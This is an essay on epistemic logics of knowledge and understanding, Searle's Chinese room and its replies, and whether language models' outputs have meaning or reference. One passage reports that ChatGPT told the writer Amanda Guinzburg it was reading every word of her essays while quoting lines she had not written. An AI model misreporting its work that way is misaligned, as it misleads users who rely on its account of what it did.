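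In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) present a logic in which concepts are combinations of properties, and an agent can be aware of a concept without being aware of the properties that define it. Ruth is aware of exotic spheres in this way. She can wonder what they are, but she doesn't know of the property that makes them exotic.

### Topics

Hawke and colleagues use topics instead of a list of sentences, as Kubyshkina and Petrolo do. A person knows *p* if *p* is true in every world she can't rule out and her knowledge covers the topic of *p*. Negating a sentence doesn't change its topic, and joining sentences with "and" or "or" combines their topics.

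Someone who knows that Jane is a lawyer and a fisherman knows that Jane is a lawyer, because the topic of the second claim is part of the topic of the first. But someone who has never heard of Plutarch may know that Jane is friendly without knowing that she isn't both unfriendly and an admirer of Plutarch, even though this follows logically. In Naumov and Ros's logic, by contrast, every agent knows and comprehends every logical truth, whatever it is about.

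Hawke and colleagues don't think topics explain all failures to draw conclusions. In their example, Mary is a New Yorker and Fred a Bostonian. Jones knows this, and he also knows which of the two cities is farther north, but he may not realise that visiting Fred would take Mary north. They suggest that he knows these things in separate frames of mind and hasn't put them together. Jonny's mistake about Glasgow is different because he has the line of Chinese and the question about Glasgow in mind during the same conversation, and thinking about them together doesn't help him.

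Appealing to topics doesn't solve Jonny's case either. The line of Chinese is about the capital of Scotland, a topic he grasps, and it has the same truth-conditions as the English sentence. He therefore knows either both or neither, the same result as under the KT-schema. If we say instead that Jonny doesn't grasp what the line is about, he no longer counts as knowing that it is true, as in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic.

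The account has trouble with mathematics as well. Hawke and colleagues accept that someone can fully grasp the claim that the number *e* is irrational and still wonder whether it is true. But if a mathematical truth holds in every possible world, their definition implies that anyone who grasps its topic knows it. To avoid this, they would need worlds where the mathematics is different, or some further condition on knowledge.

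Kubyshkina and Petrolo have a concept that describes Jonny's mistake well. They distinguish being unsure whether *p* is true from "disbelieving ignorance", in which *p* is true but is false in every other world the person considers possible. One of their examples is a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he isn't. Jonny is disbelievingly ignorant that Edinburgh is the capital, whereas somebody who had never thought about Scotland would only be unsure.

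### Degrees of understanding why

Wei's logic of understanding why assigns grades to explanations. U*ⁿp* means that the same explanation of *p*, of at least grade *n*, is available to an agent in every world she can't rule out. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is ordinary understanding, and some higher level is typical of scientists. Ideal understanding means reaching every finite level.

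A person may know that a forest burned but be unable to rule out either lightning or arson as the cause. Wei gives "lightning or arson" a lower grade than either explanation alone, even though it covers both possibilities, because it doesn't identify what started the fire.

Two of the axioms are that U*ⁿp* implies K*p*, and that reaching a level implies reaching all lower ones. Another operator expresses that one person understands why *p* better than someone else who at least knows *p*. A child who says that gravity keeps the Earth going round the Sun therefore has a better understanding of why it does so than a bystander who knows only that it does.

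If somebody asks Jonny why he knows that the line is true, he can say that Chen told him. Wei treats this as an explanation of Jonny's knowledge, not of the fact he knows, so Jonny can understand why he knows the line is true without understanding why it is true. By reflecting that Chen's word is his reason, he even moves from level 1 to level 2. The ten-year-old whose teacher told her that the odd numbers add up to squares also knows a truth she can't explain. Unlike Jonny, she understands the claim, but the logic can't express this difference because it has no operator for understanding what a sentence says.

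### The Edinburgh case in each logic

Let *p* be the line of Chinese and *q* the sentence "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". After Chen has vouched for the line and before Jonny translates it, Jonny knows that *p* is true, doesn't understand it, and doesn't know that *q*. A satisfactory logic should be able to express these three facts together. Several logics can express the third only if *p* and *q* are unrelated sentences, so their models don't record that the line is about Edinburgh. Gattinger and Wang's logic is the only one here that can express all three facts and also record what the line means.

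| Logic | Jonny knows that the line is true | He does not understand it | He does not know that Edinburgh is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epistemic logic | Yes | No | Yes, if *p* and *q* are unrelated |
| Gattinger and Wang (definitions) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naumov and Ros (several meanings) | Yes, but then he comprehends it | Yes, but then he does not know it | Yes |
| Halpern and Kets (an interpretation for each agent) | Yes, as certainty about the line as Chen interprets it | No, because he must have an interpretation | Yes |
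| Fagin and Halpern (awareness) | Only as implicit knowledge | Yes, as lack of awareness | Yes, if *p* and *q* are unrelated |
| Hawke and colleagues (topics) | No, because he would then know *q* | No, because he grasps the topic | Yes |
| Kubyshkina and Petrolo (topics and ignorance) | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Yes, and that he believes the opposite |
| Wei (understanding why) | Yes | No, only that he cannot explain why it is true | Yes, if *p* and *q* are unrelated |

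## Searle's Chinese room and its replies

Jonny cannot read the line of Chinese in his quiz book, but he knows it is a sentence and, thanks to Chen, that it is true. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a man who knows neither of these things about the Chinese he handles, yet writes perfect answers to questions in Chinese. Searle used the case to argue that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand language.

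Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

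### The man in the room

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of symbols, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, then a third with more English rules for deciding which symbols to hand back. He follows the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.

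With practice and good rules, the person in the room gives Chinese answers that nobody could distinguish from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well because he understands them. But when he answers in Chinese that a man in the story left his hamburger, he doesn't know that anyone has mentioned a hamburger. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that the person in the room lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

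*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the thought experiment tendentious for presenting Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as unintelligible. The argument would work equally well with any language the person in the room doesn't know.

The man in the room knows less than Jonny, because he doesn't know that the marks he hands back are sentences, let alone true ones. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) points out that a computer is presumably even worse off, since Searle in the room understands his instructions, wants to learn Chinese, and knows that it is a language whose words refer to things.

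Suppose someone reliable tells him, in a note in English, that the marks are Chinese sentences and that the ones he hands back are true. He now knows that each answer he writes is true. He is in Jonny's position, except that he can produce hundreds of true sentences and Jonny has only one. He could bet on them, but he still doesn't know whether anybody ate a hamburger. So more notes like this one wouldn't supply what Searle thinks is missing from the room, because he would learn from them only which sentences are true.

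Searle says that a computer asked for the sum of 2 and 2 will type "4" but has no idea that "4" means 4. He adds that the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, so it isn't merely missing information about them. The note gives the man information about his symbols. A translation would too, and would help him much more, because he reads English and knows what a hamburger is. If the computer doesn't understand English either, on Searle's view a translation would only give it more symbols.

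### Testing the premises

Searle later restated the argument with explicit premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which also collects the main replies, gives the 1984 version:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their form.
2. Human minds have mental contents, such as the belief that it is raining.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is sufficient for it.
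4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

The first premise is true of a program written on paper. But a program on a shelf does nothing, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett notes, and a computer running one is a machine whose physical states cause one another. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by replacing programs with recipes. In his version, recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe.

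The parody doesn't quite work, because a cook who followed the recipe with sand instead of flour would not get a cake. Supporters of strong AI think minds are different because any material can produce one by going through the right steps. Searle replies that the same program could run on water pipes, or on stones and a roll of toilet paper, so a mind that came from the program alone couldn't depend on the physical powers of any particular machine.

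But these machines share more than a form on paper. In each, one state leads to the next, and a different input would have led to a different result. In the 1990s Searle denied that even this was an objective fact. He thought people could interpret anything as a computer, and the molecules in a wall might count as running the word processor WordStar. Ned Block and others answer that a wall doesn't respond as the program requires when the input changes. They seem to be right, so the first premise holds for a program's text but leaves out something about a running program.

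The second premise requires that people have thoughts about things, which hardly anyone denies. Philosophers call this property intentionality. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of sentences, which are about things only because people interpret them. Dennett thinks all intentionality is derived. On his view, we say that a person or an animal has beliefs because this helps us predict what they will do. If he is right, minds have contents only in a sense in which computers might have them too.

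The third premise matters most, and the Chinese room is Searle's evidence for it. Logicians' practice also supports it, since they can specify a formal language's symbols and the rules for manipulating them before deciding what any symbol means. But Georges Rey points out that rules that concern only form can apply to symbols that do have meanings. A clerk who files letters alphabetically attends only to their spelling, but the letters still have meaning. Searle would answer that they have meaning only because people write and read them.

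Two kinds of theory try to explain how a machine's states could mean something without anybody interpreting them. According to the first, a state represents kiwis because of its connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". If that is right, the third premise may be false. According to the second, a state represents kiwis because it has the right causal links to real kiwis. This is consistent with the third premise, but it also allows that a computer connected to the world in the right way could understand.

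Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a program isn't enough by itself for thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* objects that computers might still think, since they might have whatever else thinking requires. Searle thought that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered this an empirical question and never identified those powers.

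### The system and the memorised rulebook

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this matters. He is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and they say the whole system understands Chinese. This is called the systems reply.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle rejects the suggestion that a Chinese subsystem in the man would understand, comparing it with the part of him that understands English. The English part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle also argues that if processing information were enough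 for understanding, the man's stomach might understand things too.

The weak step in Searle's argument is from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in him does". Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve equations that help us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them if asked. So a part of a person may do something that the person can't. We also can't infer that a whole lacks understanding because each of its parts lacks it, since no single neuron understands English but people do. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes that Searle has set his opponents the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates its symbols does not.

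Supporters of the virtual mind reply go further and suggest that running the program could create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. David Cole supports this by imagining a conversation that ranges beyond hamburgers. Suppose somebody asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle. In that case, we should expect Searle not to understand Chinese.

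The quiz question about Scotland shows how odd the man would be after memorising the rulebook. Suppose that, like Jonny, he thinks Glasgow is the capital. He says so in English but writes in Chinese that it is Edinburgh. Unlike Jonny, he can also write in Chinese that Glasgow is therefore not the capital, and correct anyone who writes that it is. If understanding a sentence consists in mastering its relations to other sentences, something seems to understand the Chinese sentences, but the man himself can't use any of this when he speaks English.

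The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that understanding could arise from the man's work without affecting the man's own consciousness. The virtual mind reply sounds strange, and Cole's conversation doesn't prove that there is a second mind. But Searle needed the man's failure to understand to rule out a second mind, and the conversation shows that this failure alone doesn't.

### Robots and the Chinese dictionary

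Other critics agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but they attribute this to the room's lack of contact with the outside world. People learn what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them, or by relating what others tell them to things they have seen. So these critics suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, and letting it learn by moving around and handling things.

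Searle argues that proponents of the robot reply concede that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations to the outside world. He also argues that adding these relations wouldn't make the robot understand. Suppose that Searle is inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he hands back move its legs. He doesn't know any of this, and a hamburger in front of the camera gives him only more symbols to match.

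Jerry Fodor, who accepted Searle's first point, answered the second. He thought that a man matching symbols inside a robot's head was the wrong kind of link between the robot's symbols and the world, but that this didn't make every link wrong. Tim Crane argued that if the man memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That is plausible, but he would learn as an immigrant does, by using his eyes and his understanding of people, and the computer is not supposed to have these already.

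*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Searle here and compares his answer with a recent argument by Lerchner, who traces the causes inside a robot in three stages and finds no meaning among them. But this argument seems to apply to people too. Anyone who traced the light from a hamburger into a person's eye, through the brain and out to the hand would find only physical events. Searle thinks the brain's events are of the right kind, but tracing them doesn't show why.

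The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) generalized the issue in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which asks how a system's symbols could mean something *to the system*, and not only to the people who interpret them. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up a word and finds others that she can't read. Looking those up leads her to still others, and since the dictionary is finite, she eventually returns to words she has already seen.

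She could escape from the circle if she had already learned enough of the words in some other way. For example, if she knew the words for "large", "striped" and "cat", she could learn the word for "tiger" from its definition. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must know before a dictionary can teach all the rest, and how those words differ from the others. It suggests that people probably learn the first ones by seeing and handling things, but it doesn't try to explain how.

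Harnad thought these first words needed two kinds of mental representation that aren't symbols. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes one kind as resembling the way things look, sound or feel, and the other as picking out the features that all members of a category share. A system might therefore call something a cat because it can recognise cats, and define other words using those it has connected to things in the world in this way.

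Harnad's solution resembles the robot reply, since recognising cats requires senses. But the robot in Searle's example uses the same kind of rules as before, while in Harnad's system the form of a sensory representation depends on the thing it represents, so the rules no longer operate on arbitrary shapes alone. Searle's argument covers every kind of program. Harnad, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, directed his problem only at symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules for symbols, and thought it could be solved.

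A Chinese dictionary would only have given Jonny a thousand more lines he couldn't read. Even if Chen had vouched for every definition, Jonny would have learned that they were all true, but not what they said.

### Simulated brains and other minds

Suppose that a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese woman as she reads the story, instead of using scripts about restaurants. One reply to Searle is that if she understands the story, so does the computer. Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse in the woman's brain, and the answers come out of the pipes. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated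 rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet.

Searle's original case had better support than the water-pipe case. He could imagine being in the room, so he could say that he wouldn't understand Chinese there. Nobody can imagine being a system of water pipes, so the claim that the pipes don't understand depends entirely on how absurd it sounds to say they do.

A gradual version of the example makes it harder to rely on the absurdity. Surgeons replace one of Otto's failing neurons with a device that behaves exactly as the neuron did, and Searle controls it by radio from his room, following a program. As Otto's disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons, but Otto's speech never changes. Zenon Pylyshyn remarked that, on Searle's view, Otto would presumably go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when this would happen, or whether Otto would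 notice. Searle could accept that understanding fades gradually, as a person's memory of a language can, but memory loss would show in what the person says, whereas Otto's speech does not change.

The other minds reply is that we judge whether people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so it seems unfair to deny that a computer understands if it behaves just as well. Searle answers that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that the room shows it must be more than behaviour and the computation behind it. This is a fair point, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular machine understands still has to judge from some kind of evidence, and Searle's answer is that we should stop trusting the behaviour once we learn that a program produces it.

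Searle says the same about a robot that combines everything in the earlier replies, with a simulated brain and behaviour just like a person's. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to say that the robot had thoughts if we knew nothing more about it. Once we knew that it ran on a program, he thinks we would change our minds. Some people no doubt would, but learning about the program would be a good reason to do so only if the Chinese room had already shown that programs can't produce understanding.

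### How far to trust the intuition

Searle calls it "quite obvious" that he wouldn't understand the Chinese stories. Larry Hauser objects that a person might understand something without being aware of it, so the man could be wrong about himself. This is the least promising reply, because the man's ignorance doesn't depend on how things seem to him, any more than Jonny's does. If somebody asked him in Chinese to pass the salt, he could write a polite reply but wouldn't reach for the salt. Searle needs to defend a different intuition, that nothing else in the room understands Chinese.

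Paul and Patricia Churchland compare that intuition with one about light. A man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. But he is making electromagnetic waves, which oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Steven Pinker thinks that Searle has similarly slowed down a mental process until we no longer recognise it. A man working by hand might take years to produce one answer in Chinese.

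Dennett thinks that speed matters for intelligence, because an animal that can't work out what is happening in time to react will not survive. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't prevent thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, this wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. Maudlin seems right about understanding. The slowness of the Chinese room makes our intuitions about it less trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

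The Churchlands also suggested replacing the man with a very large number of people working in parallel, as neurons do. Searle responded with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few rules, and found it just as obvious that the group didn't understand Chinese. People who weren't convinced by the Chinese room are unlikely to be convinced by the gymnasium.

### What the rulebook must contain

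Searle says little about the book, and his picture of a man matching squiggles suggests a very long phrasebook. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque examines what the book would need by imagining a simpler room, where the man doesn't know how to add. People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back the sum of each list.

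Book A is a table of answers. The man turns to the chapter that matches the first number on his list, then to the section that matches the second, and so on through twenty levels until he reaches the sum. He clearly isn't adding, even if he has memorised the book. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the sums of all pairs of single digits, and instructions for working from right to left and carrying. To add 47 and 38, the man looks up 7 and 8 in the table and reads off 15. He writes down 5 and carries 1. Then he looks up 4 and 3, which gives 7, and 7 and 1, which gives 8. The sum is 85. Levesque thinks that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, since children learn to add this way.

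Levesque uses the two books against Searle's claim that he could memorise the Chinese rulebook without learning Chinese. A book like Book A would make that possible, but no such book can exist. He argues that if there is no way to fake sums of this size without adding, it is hard to believe that anybody could fake a conversation in Chinese without knowing Chinese.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, applies a similar argument to the Chinese room. Someone outside can ask in Chinese for the sum or product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs, so a list of all the answers would need infinitely many pages. A finite book that can answer any such question must therefore contain a method, such as rules for carrying, and not just a list.

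The argument doesn't need infinity, so it doesn't matter that nobody could ask about infinitely many pairs, or that a native Chinese speaker would make mistakes with very long numbers. Choi calculates that a list with one reply for each possible hundred-word conversation, from a vocabulary of ten thousand words, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

Choi builds a measure of intelligence on the difference between a list and a method. If N is the number of independent answers that a system can give, meaning answers that can't be worked out from one another, and C is the length of its complete description, then its intelligence density is

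log N / C

Choi uses multiplication as an example. A table for single digits has 100 entries and takes up about 700 bits, while a table for all pairs of numbers up to 100 needs 10,000 entries and about 70,000 bits. Adding about 100 bits of rules for longer numbers to the small table gives a method of about 800 bits that covers everything in the large table and every longer multiplication. As the numbers get longer, N grows without limit while C stays the same. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain when its density grows without limit in this way.

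The definition does not describe knowledge in the ordinary sense. It doesn't mention correctness, which Choi treats separately, so a rulebook that made every sum one too high would meet it. Even for a correct rulebook, the definition describes a skill at producing answers, which Searle never denied the room had.

Searle also allowed the room any formal program, not just a list of answers. Schank's program used general information about restaurants to answer questions that had no prewritten answers. Searle could therefore accept that the book contains methods and still say that the man follows them without understanding.

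Levesque's example shows how this could happen. He concedes that the man with Book B may not realise that he is adding numbers, and notes that the book could use unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. Suppose it does, and that a farmer asks the man in English how many sheep she has if there are 47 in one field and 38 in the other. He has memorised everything he needs to work out the answer, but he wouldn't know that what he memorised had anything to do with sheep. If he learned from the note under the door that all his sums were true, he would know this without knowing that they were about numbers.

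A person can follow a real method for adding without understanding what the sums mean. Whether he knows how to add depends partly on what we mean by "add". The difference between following a method and understanding matters more for Chinese, because understanding "the man did not eat the hamburger" means knowing what it says.

A defender of Levesque could reply that a Chinese rulebook would have to cover sheep as well as sums, because people can ask about both at once. The man's Chinese answers would then correctly connect the number with the animals. This is good reason to think that the rulebook contains far more than Searle's picture suggests, and it makes the systems reply easier to believe. It doesn't show that the man understands, or settle whether the organisation of the answers is enough for understanding.

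Choi argues that, at least where there is a standard of correctness, meaning is whatever selection and arrangement of steps gives correct answers, so the third premise of Searle's argument is false there. This conclusion follows from Choi's definition of meaning, but Searle would reject the definition, because the man in the room carries out the right steps in the right order without knowing what his answers mean. Choi does not claim to refute Searle's second premise. He describes his account of intentionality as a competing view, and leaves understanding, as opposed to knowing, for later work.

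Choi also has an answer to Harnad. Someone who has seen a dog bark and someone who has only read about dogs can write identical sentences, so Choi infers that whatever meaning people communicate must be readable from the text alone. But if Jonny copies out the line of Chinese, his copy may be identical to one that Chen wrote, and only Chen understands it. The text can have the same meaning in both cases, but we can't tell from it whether the writer understood it.

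### From understanding to consciousness

In 1980 Searle stated his conclusion in terms of understanding and intentionality. In 2010 he said he had shown that running a program "is not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". By then he thought that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious, and in 1992 he had written that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground".

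The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. The man in the room is conscious throughout. He sees the symbols, feels bored and knows he is following rules. His English differs from his Chinese in that he knows what the English sentences say. Similarly, Jonny learns what the line means from Chen's translation without becoming any more conscious.

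Searle could answer that understanding a sentence is itself a conscious experience, and that the man has this experience only in English. Dennett thinks this confuses meaning with the consciousness of meaning. Even if nobody can get the consciousness of meaning from symbols alone, it doesn't follow that nobody can get meaning from them. If a state means "kiwi" because of its causal links to kiwis, for example, nobody has to be aware of those links for it to have that meaning.

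Whether something understands language and whether it is conscious can also be questions with different answers. A dog may be conscious without understanding any sentence, and a computer might conceivably understand sentences without being conscious. If Searle was right to link understanding to consciousness, we would have to decide whether a machine has experiences before deciding whether it understands Chinese, and even very good answers in Chinese could not show that it has experiences. Searle's original question was instead whether the machine knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

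## Whether a language model's words mean anything

Unlike the man in Searle's room, a language model such as ChatGPT follows rules that nobody wrote. Engineers begin with a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. They split an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. In an example from *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle 2024), the network must predict "mat" after "the cat sat on the". The finished model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Most companies also train their models on people's ratings of the answers.

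Searle could say that training a language model, rather than programming it, makes no difference to whether it understands. Someone could print out the trained model's numbers, and the man in the room could do the multiplications by hand and pass back good Chinese answers without understanding them. But training does affect where any meaning could come from. In 1968 Terry Winograd built SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about toy blocks, and he decided what "red" and "block" stood for. Nobody decides this for a language model, so if its words stand for anything, it must be because of the people who wrote the text or something that happens in training.

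Whether the words mean anything is also a different question from whether the model understands them. A photocopy of the page in Jonny's quiz book means the same as the original, even though the photocopier doesn't understand Chinese.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computers, argued that a system can't learn meaning from any amount of text alone. In their thought experiment, retold in *Agentic Large Language Models*, two people stranded on separate islands write to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander needs help with a bear, it can't give useful advice because it has no access to the things the words are about.

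The octopus argument has not held up well as a prediction about what machines would be able to write. Language models give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about bears. But an octopus that had tapped a million cables, including those of park rangers, might give good advice too, and we could still ask whether it knew what a bear was. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

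Many of today's systems also process images and sound, and some carry out tasks on a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a program that deletes a file and then can't open it. The failure provides the program with some feedback about the word "delete". The textbook adds that such feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, and that nobody seems to have tested whether acting changes how a model represents words.

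### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument that doesn't depend on the model's isolation from bears:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.
3. So the strings that language models produce have no literal meaning.

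To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume that she is talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If it is false, "bat" meant the animal because that was what she intended, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant the equipment.

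Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. Words such as "tall" raise it too. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Some words are neither ambiguous nor vague in this way, so the argument needs a further step. Any string of letters could have meant anything, and it gets its meaning only from a community's conventions. These differ between communities, so "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker's intentions must determine which conventions apply. These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat,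 and she intends the animal simply because her concept of the animal led her to speak.

They give several reasons for denying that models have even unconscious intentions. Tokens are strings that occur often, and many are not units of meaning. Each token gets one number, so the string "bat" starts out the same whichever kind of bat the text is about. Engineers can train the same sort of network on brain scans or proteins, and nothing in the calculation marks its input as language. Training rewards only predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and wants to say so, whereas the model calculates which tokens are likely to follow the question.

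The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of the calculation. A modern network then recalculates the vector for each word (the list of numbers that represents it) using the words around it. As Schüle explains, "play" gets a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". So a model can be in one state when the text is about animals and in another when it is about cricket, and the difference affects which words come next. That is quite close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an unconscious intention in Sita. They could reply that the model's states concern only which tokens go with which, but their argument would then depend mostly on that reply. The point about proteins is also weak, since nerve cells that deal with speech work in much the same way as those that deal with sight.

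### What people learn from a chatbot

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn so much from a chatbot's sentences even if those sentences are meaningless. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and so gives it what they call ersatz meaning. She takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and plainly false. She would do the same if ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. This pretence often leads people to true beliefs and even to knowledge.

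On this view, though, the reader doesn't learn by testimony, because nobody has told her anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how she does learn. A chatbot may be more like a thermometer than a friend. People can know the temperature by reading a thermometer if it is reliable and they have reason to think so, even though it doesn't tell them anything in the way Chen tells Jonny things. Likewise, how often a chatbot is right about the kind of question being asked is what matters to its user.

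Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how GPT-5 helped the journalist Ezra Klein find a camp for his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. They also describe how ChatGPT failed the writer Amanda Guinzburg when she asked it to help her choose which of her essays to show to a literary agent. Its replies assured her that it was reading every word but quoted lines she hadn't written.

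Jonny could have used a chatbot instead of Chen. If it had correctly translated the line of Chinese and confirmed that the line was true, and he had good reason to trust it on both points, he would have learned that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. He would have learned this whether or not the chatbot understood either language, just as Ruth's brother learns about the exotic sphere from Ruth, who barely understands the news she passes on. So the fact that people gain knowledge from a model is weak evidence that it understands.

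### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a conflict between three claims:

- Chatbots produce meaningful sentences.
- A sentence is meaningful only if whoever produced it intended to communicate something.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that a language model's sentences are meaningful. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, accept that they are meaningful and hold that chatbots have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires an intention to communicate.

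Stone and Stojnić begin with complaints like Guinzburg's. To object that ChatGPT's claim to have read the essays was false, we have to assume that it said something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the claim was false on the interpretation that any reader would pretend it had. Stone and Stojnić think that if we rely too much on this kind of answer, a lot of human speech will turn out meaningless too. For example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about school but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse gives a patient a test at four. The doctor never meant to order a test, but it would be bizarre to say that the nurse only imagined that the message meant something.

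A defender of intentions can reply that the doctor did mean something by the message, though not to the nurse. Slips of the tongue are harder for the defender to explain. Someone who says "tennis bat" while talking about a tennis racket has used the word "bat" without intending to. Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that an idea activates several related words in memory and the speaker sometimes says the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić infer that which word a person uses depends on which stored word she drew on and where that word came from. For example, "racket", the sports equipment, goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket", the noise, began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound.

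On this account, as on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, what Sita said was false, because she drew on the stored word for the animal. Her case therefore doesn't show that intentions are needed.

Stone and Stojnić's account applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot has something like a store of words with the right histories. They argue that training provides this. It pushes the vectors for some occurrences of "racket" towards those of words such as "tennis" and "serve", and so sorts the occurrences much as a person has to when she first hears a word used in an unfamiliar way. They can't appeal to the designers' intentions, as one can for a bank's form letters or a sign at a railway station, because no designer decides what a chatbot will say or how. But they think that having a meaning is "a low bar", and that a sentence can have one without its producer having a mind, let alone understanding the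 sentence.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask only whether a model's words refer to things. They compare ants that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same words to a friend. Gödel proved this, not Peano, but the only thing Luke has ever read about Peano is a short article that makes the same mistake. Luke has still said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

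Luke has no experience of Peano, and his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to the man himself. They then suppose that a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. Its input was a string of letters with a history that led back to Peano. If the model counts as a member of the community, its word refers to him too, even if it lacks beliefs or experiences.

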